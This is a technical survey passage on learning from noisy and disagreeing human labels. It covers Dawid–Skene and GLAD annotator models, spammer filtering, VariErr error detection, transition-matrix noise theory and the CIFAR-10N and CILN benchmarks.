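The M-step recomputes the class shares and confusion matrices, counting each item partly towards every class in proportion to w_i(k):

p_k = average of w_i(k) over all items

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of w_i(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of w_i(k) over all items that j labelled)

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same 200 photos as "cat" or "dog". All three agree on 90 photos. Ben alone disagrees with the other two on 42, Cleo alone on 42, and Ana alone on 26. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each pattern of votes is as common as the same pattern with "cat" and "dog" swapped. Each class then makes up half the photos, and each annotator's confusion matrix depends only on that annotator's accuracy.

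If the majority vote is the first guess, Ana matches it on 174 photos, which gives an accuracy of 0.87, and Ben and Cleo match it on 158 each, which gives 0.79. Now take a photo that Ana labels "dog" and the others label "cat". The E-step gives

cat: 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.041

dog: 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.019

After rescaling, the probability of "cat" is 0.68, so the M-step counts this photo as 0.68 of a cat and 0.32 of a dog. Doing the same for all 200 photos changes Ana's estimated accuracy to 0.85 and the others' to 0.74, and the next E-step lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.59. This probability falls below one half on the seventh round and settles at 0.38, with estimated accuracies of 0.9 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben and Cleo.

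The model ranks Ana's answer above the majority's because, on the other photos, Ana agrees with each colleague 66% of the time, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other only 58%. This pattern fits Ana usually being right and the other two making separate mistakes. The votes would fit equally well if all three were usually wrong and the class names were swapped, but starting from the majority vote steers the procedure away from that solution.

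### Adding item difficulty

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that modelling an annotator with a confusion matrix assumes the annotator is equally accurate on every item in a class. Suppose half the photos are sharp and annotators label them correctly 98% of the time, while the other half are blurred and annotators label them correctly 60% of the time, for an average accuracy of 79%. If ten annotators split 6–4 on a blurred photo, a model that uses the average accuracy computes odds of (0.79 / 0.21)², or about 14 to 1, in favour of the majority answer. The correct odds are (0.6 / 0.4)², or 2.25 to 1. The model therefore gives that answer a 93% probability when it should give 69%, and it is most overconfident about the items that annotators disagree on.

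Uneven difficulty also breaks the independence assumption, because errors concentrate on the blurred photos. In this example, two annotators both mislabel a photo 8% of the time, while a model that assumes a constant accuracy of 79% predicts 4.4%. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) reports a similar misfit in the Dawid–Skene model, which failed to reproduce the observed rating patterns. Adding item-level terms, including one for difficulty, improved both the fit and the predictions.

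A well-known model with such a term is GLAD, the Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, from 2009. It gives the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−α_j β_i))

where α_j is the annotator's ability and β_i is, despite the model's name, the easiness of the item. An annotator with ability 1 is right 98% of the time on an item with easiness 3.9, and 60% of the time on one with easiness 0.41. Doubling the ability raises the 60% to 69%. An annotator with ability 0 is right half the time on everything, and an item with easiness 0 reduces everyone to guessing. EM can estimate abilities, easiness and hidden classes together. Another approach, in *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017), sorts items into a few difficulty levels and gives each annotator a separate confusion matrix for each level. This is more flexible but needs far more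 data. With ten classes and three levels, each annotator has 270 free parameters instead of 90.

GLAD can therefore attribute a 60/40 split either to careless annotators or to a difficult item, depending on how well those annotators labeled other items. But it assumes that each item has one correct answer. A blurred photo of a cat and a sentence with two valid readings both appear as difficult items, and the model doesn't show why they are difficult.

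### Filtering out careless annotators

Researchers also use estimates of reliability to decide whose labels to throw away. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how this changes the label distribution, using two datasets that had kept the labels of known spammers. These were people whom quality checks had identified as not doing the task properly. In DICES-350, 123 annotators, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. The other is a survey of 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, about their opinions of crowd work.

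Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with three common methods and removed the lowest scorers. The first method scores annotators by their average agreement with others, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The second, CrowdTruth, weights agreement by the ambiguity of the item. The third, MACE, is related to the Dawid–Skene model and treats each annotator as either giving the correct label or spamming with a label drawn from that annotator's own distribution. On DICES, kappa and MACE identified spammers best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators, and the filters usually also reduced the variety of answers.

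The filters did well on artificial spammers who clicked at random, but most real spammers had label patterns much like everyone else's, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat a single answer. Measuring agreement is a poor way to detect that behaviour. Suppose honest annotators independently answer "safe" 60% of the time on every item. Two of them will agree 52% of the time. Someone who always clicks "safe" without reading will agree with them 60% of the time, and so will appear more reliable than the honest annotators. A sincere annotator who considers every item unsafe will agree with them only 40% of the time, so the filter will remove that person first.

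The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the spammer labels may contain mistakes. Still, the problem follows from how agreement scores work and is likely to arise wherever honest people differ. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other signals, such as the time spent on each item and test questions with unambiguous answers. Such questions, which ChaosNLI used, can catch inattention without penalising an unusual opinion on a contested item.

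### Asking annotators to reconsider

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to find labelling errors by asking annotators to explain their labels. Their dataset, VariErr, contains 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. In the first round, four annotators with training in computational linguistics gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, for a total of 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the anonymized explanations for each item, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. This second round produced 7,732 judgements.

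The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation in the second round. This roughly tests whether annotators would withdraw the label on reflection. By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels given to the 500 items (14.7%) were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of distinct labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but much of the variation remained.

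The test has some weaknesses. Annotators saw the other explanations before judging their own, so some may have given up a defensible minority view. One item pairs a context in which newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator who chose contradiction later rejected that label, although two of the other three accepted the explanation for it. Conversely, an annotator who misunderstands an item both times will approve their own mistake. The 14.7% figure also comes from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the rate in ordinary data may be quite different.

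Researchers can use VariErr to test automatic error detectors on natural mistakes. Each detector ranks the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The ranking is scored by average precision, which has a maximum of 100, and a random order scores 14.7. Datamaps, an established method, trains a model on the labels and flags those that the model gave a low probability during training. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how well each of the annotators' explanations supported its label. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write the explanations as well as judge them, and its best result came from Llama 3.3 70B.

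| Basis for the ranking | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 24 |
| EVADE with Llama 3.3 70B | 26.8 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Fewest approvals by the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

The best ranking used the four annotators' votes and broke ties with Datamaps, for an average precision of 50.4. Even the better methods confused errors with unpopular but valid answers. Nearly all of GPT-4's false alarms were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. Both studies used language models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

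Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing label errors helps a model predict how people's labels will split. They trained two small language models on VariErr labels and compared the predictions with the label distributions of other ChaosNLI items, each labelled by 100 people. Removing the errors that annotators found in their own work made the predictions worse. For BERT, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distributions rose from 0.17 to 0.25. Removing the errors that language models found improved the F1 score, a measure of how well the single predicted labels match, but raised the divergence in 23 of 24 set-ups.

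These results do not show that the removed labels were valid. The researchers gave equal probability to every label that an item kept, so deleting one of two labels changed a 50/50 target to 100% for the other, which may have made the models overconfident. The ChaosNLI distributions also include crowd workers' mistakes, and a model trained on cleaner labels will not reproduce them.

### Dividing the variation between items and people

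Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, applied a method from survey research and psychological testing to VariErr. Their model describes the log-odds that a label is wrong, meaning the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error, as a sum:

log-odds of error = constant + item effect + annotator effect + round effect

Fitting the model yields a standard deviation for each effect, and a larger one means that the effect matters more. Chew and colleagues fitted the model with two definitions of a wrong label. When they counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, errors depended mainly on the item, with standard deviations of 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for rounds. An item one standard deviation harder than average had about twice the odds of an error. When they instead counted a label as wrong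 if its own annotator later rejected it, errors depended almost entirely on the annotator, with standard deviations of 1.19 for annotators and 0.05 for items. This version has no round effect.

Ambiguity had opposite effects under the two definitions. Annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus on items the researchers classed as ambiguous, compared with other items, but about a third lower odds of rejecting their own label. The ninefold increase is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the same annotations. The lower odds of rejection are more informative, and suggest that people tend to stand by their readings of ambiguous items even when others disagree.

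Chew and colleagues also modelled whether each judge accepted each explanation. The effects had standard deviations of 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for particular pairings of writer and judge, and 0.13 for writers. They conclude that VariErr fits the idea of several individual truths better than one shared truth, but their figures support this only in part. By their own criterion, individual truths should produce writer and pairing effects much larger than the item effect, and both are smaller. The large judge effect may mean only that some annotators are stricter than others. With just four annotators, any estimate of how much people vary is also very uncertain. Chew and colleagues caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training.

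### Remove, model or preserve

Researchers who accept this evidence can still differ about how to handle annotator disagreement. Plank divides existing methods into those that resolve it, by combining labels or dropping items with low agreement, and those that embrace it.

The case for resolving disagreement is strongest when there is a correct answer and someone has to act on it. A patient needs one treatment, and a mistaken diagnosis isn't worth preserving as a perspective. Weighting annotators by their track record can get closer to the correct answer than either a vote or the raw distribution of labels, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo. In VariErr, annotators no longer defended about one in seven of their own labels, at least on contested items, and a dataset that preserves every label includes these. Jiang and de Marneffe also note that applications such as automated fact-checking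 need a definite answer. Dropping divided items is harder to defend than combining their labels because, as Plank notes, it wastes data and can make models perform worse.

A second view is that disagreement is useful information. Gantt and colleagues improved accuracy by modelling individual annotators, and other methods train a model to predict the label distribution directly. This argument for keeping the disagreement holds only if doing so improves the model.

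Xu and colleagues reject that condition. They argue that legitimate variation is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. Their argument is most persuasive for questions with no factual answer. If 40% of people find a comment offensive and 60% do not, labeling it "not offensive" by majority vote leaves out the 40%'s view rather than correcting an error. An accuracy score computed against the same vote will not reveal this loss. The need for a single decision does not fully justify discarding the minority view either. Xu and colleagues point out that courts issue one binding ruling by majority and still publish the dissenting opinions.

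Preserving variation for its own sake still requires some way to exclude slips, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge remains a practical problem. They also recommend recruiting annotators like survey respondents, with quotas for different groups, because otherwise the data preserve only the views of the people who happened to be hired. Xu and Jurgens add that someone must still decide whose perspectives to keep, and that the richer data cost more to collect and model.

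The three positions conflict more over how to train models than over what data to store. Plank and Xu et al. both urge dataset creators to release every annotator's individual labels. Researchers can use these to estimate hidden classes with the Dawid–Skene model or to estimate label distributions, but they can't do either from a file that contains only the label chosen by vote for each item.

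## Uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Most mathematical work on label noise adopts the hidden-label reading, in which every instance has one clean label. The models differ in what the chance of a wrong label may depend on. In the simplest model, this chance is the same for every instance, and in the most general, it can vary from one instance to the next.

### The transition matrix

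For an instance x and K possible classes, the transition matrix T(x) is a K × K table of probabilities:

T_ij(x) = P(recorded label is j, given that the clean label is i and the instance is x)

The diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label, and each row adds up to 1. The table resembles a confusion matrix from the Dawid–Skene model, but it belongs to an instance, averaged over whoever might label it, while a confusion matrix belongs to one annotator. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) gives the probability of each recorded label as

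P(recorded label is j | x) = Σ_i T_ij(x) × P(clean label is i | x)

If a photo certainly shows a cat, its label distribution π(x) is the "cat" row of T(x). When annotators split 60/40 between "cat" and "dog" on such a photo, its flip rate ρ(x), the probability that the recorded label is wrong, is 0.4.

The three main families of noise restrict T(x) to different degrees. Under uniform noise, every instance has the same matrix, with 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε/(K − 1) everywhere else, as if annotators occasionally picked a wrong class at random. Class-conditional noise also uses one matrix for all instances, but its entries can take any values. Trucks can then be mislabeled as automobiles more often than as frogs, although a blurred photo of a truck has the same chance of a wrong label as a sharp one. Instance-dependent noise allows a different matrix for each instance. With ten classes, uniform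 noise has one unknown parameter and class-conditional noise has 90. Instance-dependent noise has 90 for every image, or 4.5 million for a training set of 50,000.

### How uneven noise changes the ranking of classifiers

Suppose there are two classes, and the flip rate ρ(x) varies from instance to instance but does not depend on which class is the clean one. Call such flips symmetric. A classifier that is right about the clean label of x disagrees with the recorded label with probability ρ(x). A classifier that is wrong about the clean label disagrees with probability 1 − ρ(x), which is higher by 1 − 2ρ(x). Averaging over all instances gives an identity that Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, use to study noisy training:

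noisy error = average of ρ(x) + average of (1 − 2ρ(x)) × e(x)

Here e(x) is 1 where the classifier is wrong about the clean label and 0 where it is right. The first term is the same for every classifier. The second is the clean error with each mistake weighted by 1 − 2ρ(x). A mistake on a photo with a flip rate of 0.02 has a weight of 0.96, and one on a photo with a flip rate of 0.4 has a weight of 0.2.

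If every label has the same probability ρ of being flipped, a classifier's error on the noisy labels is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × its error on the clean labels. At a flip rate of 20%, classifiers with clean errors of 10% and 15% have noisy errors of 26% and 29%. Uniform noise with ρ below one half shrinks the differences in error between classifiers, which makes them harder to detect in a small sample, but it doesn't change how the classifiers rank.

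Uneven noise can make the less accurate of two models score higher on the noisy labels. Suppose that 60% of the photos in a collection were taken at night and 40% in daytime, and that the labels are flipped at a rate of 0.4 for night photos and 0.05 for daytime photos. Suppose also that a simple model can fit only one of these groups and is wrong about every photo in the other.

| Region the model fits | Clean error | Noisy error |
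|---|---|---|
| A (60% of photos, flip rate 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62 |
| B (40% of photos, flip rate 0.05) | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38 |

Minimizing the noisy error selects the model that fits B, although the model that fits A would make fewer mistakes on the clean labels. Getting all of A wrong adds only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the noisy error, while getting all of B wrong adds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Training would select the model that fits A if the flip rate in A were below 0.2. It would also do so if the noise were uniform at the same average rate, 26%, since the noisy errors would then be 0.45 for the model that fits A and 0.55 for the model that fits B. The original result also holds under the less extreme assumption that each model guesses at random in the region it does not fit, which gives noisy errors of 0.44 for the model that fits A and 0.32 for the model that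 fits B.

Manwani and Sastry give a similar example with 16 points and a curved boundary that no straight line can reproduce. The best line misclassifies two points. With flip rates of 0.4 on three of the points and 0.125 on a fourth, a line that misclassifies four points has a lower error on the noisy labels.

Both examples work only if every available classifier makes some clean errors. A classifier with no clean errors has a weighted term of zero. If every flip rate is below one half, no classifier's weighted term can be negative, so the perfect classifier also has the lowest noisy error.

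The identity applies to the error rate, which neural networks do not minimize directly. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) extends these results to losses whose values for the two possible labels add up to a constant. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition, because its two values add up to 1.39 for a prediction of 0.5 and to 4.62 for 0.99. Manwani and Sastry also prove that squared error tolerates uniform noise, but not uneven noise, when the classifier is linear, and conclude that the other common losses they examined do not tolerate noise in general. Even uniform noise may therefore affect a model of limited flexibility trained with cross-entropy.

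### When the most probable label survives

A sufficiently flexible model does not have to fit one region at the expense of another. Noise then matters mainly when it changes an instance's most probable label, which is the one the Bayes classifier picks.

Clean labels can themselves be uncertain. If 60% of equally blurred photos show cats, the clean label of such a photo is "cat" with probability η = 0.6. Let ρ₊ be the flip rate when the clean label is "cat" and ρ₋ the flip rate when it is "dog". Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, start from the formula

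P(recorded label is "cat") = (1 − ρ₊) × η + ρ₋ × (1 − η)

With symmetric flips, both rates equal ρ, and the formula becomes

P(recorded label is "cat") − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ) × (η − 1/2)

If both classes have the same flip rate ρ, and ρ is below one half, the clean and noisy probabilities of "cat" are on the same side of one half. For example, when ρ is 0.3, a clean probability of 0.6 becomes 0.54, so "cat" is still the better answer. This holds even if ρ varies between photos, as long as it stays below one half.

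Unequal flip rates can change which label a model predicts. If 30% of cats are labelled "dog" and 10% of dogs are labelled "cat", a photo with a clean "cat" probability of 0.6 is labelled "cat" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46. A model that learns the recorded labels perfectly will answer "dog". Class-conditional noise can cause this error even if neither flip rate varies between photos, while symmetric noise cannot cause it even if its rate varies widely.

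The noise changes the more likely label only for photos whose clean probability of "cat" is between 0.5 and 0.67. If every clean label is certain, no photo is affected, because the probability of a recorded "cat" is 0.7 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. Someone who knows the flip rates can correct the error by moving the threshold. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, compare the recorded probability with 1/2 − (ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 instead of one half. In the example that threshold is 0.4, so a photo with a recorded probability of 0.46 is correctly classified as "cat".

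Menon and colleagues prove a theorem about what a model can learn under symmetric flips. Define a classifier's excess error as its error minus that of the Bayes classifier. If no flip rate exceeds ρ_max, and ρ_max is below one half, then every classifier satisfies

excess clean error ≤ excess noisy error / (1 − 2ρ_max)

An algorithm that approaches the lowest possible error on noisy labels as its data grow will therefore also approach the lowest possible error on clean labels, even when it is not given the flip rates.

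The two-region example is consistent with this theorem, but the guarantee is weak in that case. The model that fits B has a noisy error of 0.38, 0.12 above the Bayes classifier's 0.26. With a maximum flip rate of 0.4, the theorem limits the excess clean error to 0.12 / (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.6, and the model's clean error is exactly 0.6. Collecting more data would not help, because the model is too simple to reduce its noisy error further.

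The theorem also does not extend to decisions with a threshold other than one half. Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever the probability of disease exceeds 0.2. A formula from Menon and colleagues gives the equivalent threshold for the recorded labels as 0.2 + 0.6 × ρ(x). That is 0.26 for a patient with a flip rate of 0.1 and 0.44 for a patient with a flip rate of 0.4, so no single threshold works for both.

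Uneven noise can also change the order in which a model ranks instances. A patient with a clean probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.4 has a recorded probability of 0.58, which is lower than the 0.68 for a patient with a clean probability of 0.7 and a flip rate of 0.05. Menon and colleagues prove that symmetric noise preserves the order if flip rates are highest where the clean label is most uncertain and fall as it becomes more certain in either direction. This pattern is plausible for human annotators, who make more mistakes on difficult cases.

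The researchers added noise of this kind to the labels of handwritten sixes and sevens, after removing the images closest to the boundary. With 30% of the training labels flipped, a standard linear method classified 94% of the test digits correctly, and a method suited to such noise classified 96% correctly. With 45% flipped, just below the 50% limit, the figures were 69% and 81%.

### Bounded noise and the cost of computation

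Massart noise, or bounded noise, assumes only that no flip rate exceeds some ρ_max below one half. Within that limit, an adversary can choose each instance's flip rate. Theorists usually study it with halfspaces, classifiers that check whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, and assume that an unknown halfspace gives every clean label correctly. By the reweighting identity, this halfspace also has the lowest error on the noisy labels. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that the amount of data needed to learn it is well understood, but the computing time has been an open problem since the 1980s.

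The same paper reports that, until fairly recently, nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee even 49% error when ρ_max was 1%. An algorithm from 2019 achieves, in polynomial time, an error of ρ_max plus an arbitrarily small amount. That guarantee depends on the highest flip rate, ρ_max, not the average. Suppose 1% of instances have a flip rate of 0.4 and the rest have none. The correct halfspace then has an error of 0.4% on the noisy labels, but the algorithm only guarantees an error of at most about 40%.

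A much better general algorithm probably does not exist. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of ρ_max, even when the best halfspace has a tiny error. The proof assumes that Learning with Errors, a cryptographic problem, is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. This gap does not arise under uniform noise, because the lowest possible noisy error is already ρ_max.

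Stronger assumptions about the inputs make the problem easier. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm for Gaussian features. With d features, its running time grows as d raised to a power of order log(1/γ), where γ is the share of the rarer class or the target accuracy, whichever is larger. It is therefore polynomial when the classes are balanced and grows faster when one is rare. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) finds that Massart noise is no harder than uniform noise when no instance lies close to the boundary. It also describes Massart noise as more realistic because it allows some unevenness.

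However, these are worst-case results about simple classifiers. Annotators do not choose their mistakes to make an algorithm fail, so the results are weak evidence about how hard an ordinary dataset is to learn.

### Human noise in CIFAR-10N

To find out which family real annotation noise belongs to, researchers need a dataset with both human and clean labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced one, CIFAR-10N, which has three labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The paper treats the original CIFAR-10 labels as clean.

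All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images. The dataset has three sets of single labels, one from each round of answers, with noise rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%. A majority vote, with a random choice when all three labels differ, reduces the rate to 9.03%. A "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one. Its noise rate is 40.21%, so the other 59.79% of the images received three correct labels. The remaining unanimous images, 0.48% of the total or about 240, received the same wrong label three times.

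These figures are incompatible with uniform noise. If every label were wrong independently with probability 17.7%, about 44% of the images would have at least one wrong label, and only about three images would have the same wrong label three times. Voting would reduce the noise rate to about 6%, or to 8% if all mistakes on an image went to the same wrong class. In CIFAR-10N, mistakes are concentrated on particular images, so voting removes fewer of the mistakes.

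Differences between classes could also concentrate mistakes, so Wei and colleagues tested whether the noise was class-conditional. They used the internal features of a trained network to sort each class's images into five groups by similarity, and counted how often each group received each label. They then generated artificial class-conditional labels with the same average transition matrix as the human labels. If the human noise were class-conditional, the human and artificial label frequencies should differ only about as much as two artificial sets differ when the grouping changes slightly.

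The test rejected this hypothesis with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the ten repetitions used altered copies of the same images and so were not independent. A p-value also does not measure how large the difference is.

The size of the difference between human and class-conditional noise is clearer from its effect on training. Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, separately on the human labels and on artificial class-conditional labels with the same transition matrix, then measured accuracy on clean test labels.

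| Training labels | Noise rate | Standard training, human noise | Standard training, artificial noise | DivideMix, human noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 92.9% | – | 95.4% |
| Vote of three | 9.03% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Single label, first round | 17.23% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 95.2% |
| Worst of three | 40.21% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.6% |

With standard training, human noise reduced accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points more than artificial noise with the same class confusions. The gap depends on the training method, however. It almost disappeared with DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled, and another method, ELR, did slightly better on human noise than on artificial noise. (DivideMix also uses two networks and extra data augmentation, which may explain part of its high accuracy.)

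The gap was also small on CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and one human label per image. Standard training lost only 1.2 points more to human noise, even though 40.20% of the labels differ from the originals. Some of those differences are not mistakes. For example, several photos of a man holding a flatfish were originally labeled "flatfish", but annotators labeled them "man". Both labels are correct, so the assumption of one clean label per image does not hold for these photos.

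### Workers or images

A noise rate of nearly 18% is high for choosing between ten familiar categories, and could result from poor images, careless workers or both. CIFAR-10H is a useful comparison because its images come from the same collection. Its workers earned 0.75 cents per image and had to pass attention checks. CIFAR-10N workers earned a base rate of 0.3 cents per image, plus a large bonus if they completed more tasks than average. Wei and colleagues did not check workers' answers against known labels, and rejected only workers whose answers followed a regular pattern.

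The results suggest that less careful work contributed to the noise in CIFAR-10N. About 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H, but CIFAR-10N workers disagreed on 39.7% of the images with only three labels per image. Even if they had disagreed on every image in the most difficult 30%, which is unlikely with so few labels, they would also have had to disagree on nearly 10% of the dataset that CIFAR-10H workers usually agreed on.

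The images also contribute to the mistakes. Wei and colleagues assigned tasks to workers at random, so differences in carefulness between workers should spread mistakes evenly across images. They would not cause three independent workers to make mistakes on the same images, or give different groups of similar-looking images within a class different patterns of mistakes. Because one project labelled the test set and the other the training set, the comparison cannot show exactly how much of the 18% comes from the annotators and how much from the images. But it does show that T(x) depends on how the annotators were recruited and supervised as well as on x.

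### What it takes to estimate T(x)

If we knew the flip rates, we could correct the ranking in the two-region example. Under symmetric flips, Menon and colleagues recover the clean ranking by weighting each training example by 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)). The weights are 5 in region A and 1.1 in region B, so training selects the model that fits A. This correction is sensitive to errors in the estimated flip rates. If we estimated the rate in A as 0.45 instead of 0.4, the weight there would double to 10.

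The recorded labels alone are not enough to determine the flip rates. If photos like x are labeled "cat" 60% of the time, they could all show cats, with a flip rate of 0.4, or only 60% of them could show cats, with no flips. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes T(x) as unidentifiable under instance-dependent noise. Every method of estimating T(x) adds an assumption or extra information.

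The most common assumption is that noise is class-conditional. Many methods also assume that the data contain anchor points, instances that certainly belong to a known class. If a photo is certainly a cat and a model of the recorded labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the flip rate for cats must be 0.3. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) notes that at least one estimator works without anchor points, but that estimating a separate flip rate for each instance is generally difficult.

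Researchers disagree about how much harm the class-conditional assumption does when it is false. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) adopts it and says it has worked in practice even where noise may vary between instances. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods based on a single transition matrix performed much worse under instance-dependent noise than under uniform noise. Results on CIFAR-10N are closer to the second paper's findings. Correcting the loss with one matrix improved on standard training by at most about two percentage points, and the gap between human and artificial noise remained at 4 to 7 points.

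Other methods let T(x) vary but limit how it varies. Cheng and colleagues assume that similar instances have similar matrices, because people tend to confuse similar-looking images in the same way. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists further assumptions, such as a bound on the noise rate or noise that depends on the parts of an image. It proposes a causal model that also uses the distribution of instances in each class. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) replaces the clean label with the Bayes classifier's choice. The method collects examples for which existing techniques can determine that choice, then trains a network on them to predict the transitions.

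Extra information can partly replace these assumptions. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* uses a confidence score for each recorded label. Zhu and colleagues estimate flip rates by comparing recorded labels with correct labels that experts supplied for a small set of instances. They relabel only instances whose recorded probability is well away from the corrected threshold. For the rest, they either consult experts or draw a new random label in every round of training, using the estimated clean probability, to preserve the uncertainty.

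Collecting several labels per instance also helps. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x), where "informative" means that no row of the matrix is a combination of the other rows. This agrees with the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose pattern of agreement revealed their error rates. But T(x) can be hard to estimate even when it is identifiable. CIFAR-10N has three labels for every image, which Wei and colleagues considered too few to estimate a single image's matrix, even with the clean label available. They had to pool similar images, which again assumes that those images share a matrix.

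Even a correct noise transition matrix does not guarantee a better classifier. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) proves that correcting the loss with known noise rates usually improves predictions for instances with many near-duplicates in the training data. For rare instances, correction has a substantial chance of doing worse than training on the uncorrected labels. With a symmetric flip rate of 0.4, the standard corrected loss is three times the loss for the recorded label minus twice the loss for the other label. This weighted loss is accurate on average over many labels, but a rare instance may have only one label, which could be wrong.

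### Noise from corrupted images

CIFAR-10N shows that human noise depends on the image, but it doesn't let researchers vary what makes an image difficult. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) create the difficulty themselves by applying a known corruption, such as blur, fog or reduced contrast, at one of several strengths. A small group of classifiers then labels the result. Averaging their predictions gives a soft label, and picking one classifier at random gives a hard label. The benchmark, CILN, has 90 settings, of which 45 use CIFAR-10 photographs, 30 use handwritten digits and 15 use census records with missing or altered values.

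The benchmark provides an estimated label distribution for each instance, so Islam and colleagues can measure how far the noise is from being class-conditional. They average the squared distance between each instance's label distribution and the average distribution for its class. The result is zero for class-conditional noise, and it was positive in every setting.

The unevenness score does not always increase with the noise rate. On CIFAR-10, severe pixelation produced 58% noise and a score of 0.219, while a moderate glass-like blur produced 65% noise and a score of 0.191. Once a corruption is strong enough, it makes many images difficult in the same way, and the noise becomes more even again.

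Islam and colleagues compared CILN with PL-IDN, an earlier benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label uncorrupted photos. They used several methods to train models on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 photos with labels from each benchmark, then measured accuracy on clean labels. One method, Co-Teaching, trains two networks that select low-loss examples for each other, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit.

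| Source of the noise | Noise rate | Standard training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At about 10% noise, the source of the noise made little difference. At nearly 50%, Co-Teaching lost more than 20 percentage points when the noise came from corruptions, and fell well below standard training. Islam and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels that accumulate in one class. Gaussian noise, for example, made the classifiers label so many different objects "frog" that only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. Such systematic mistakes can be as easy to fit as correct labels, so a method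 that selects examples with low losses keeps them.

DivideMix was about 15 points less accurate than standard training even at 10% noise, but it reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10N at a similar noise rate. Its poor results here may therefore reflect the training set-up as well as the noise.

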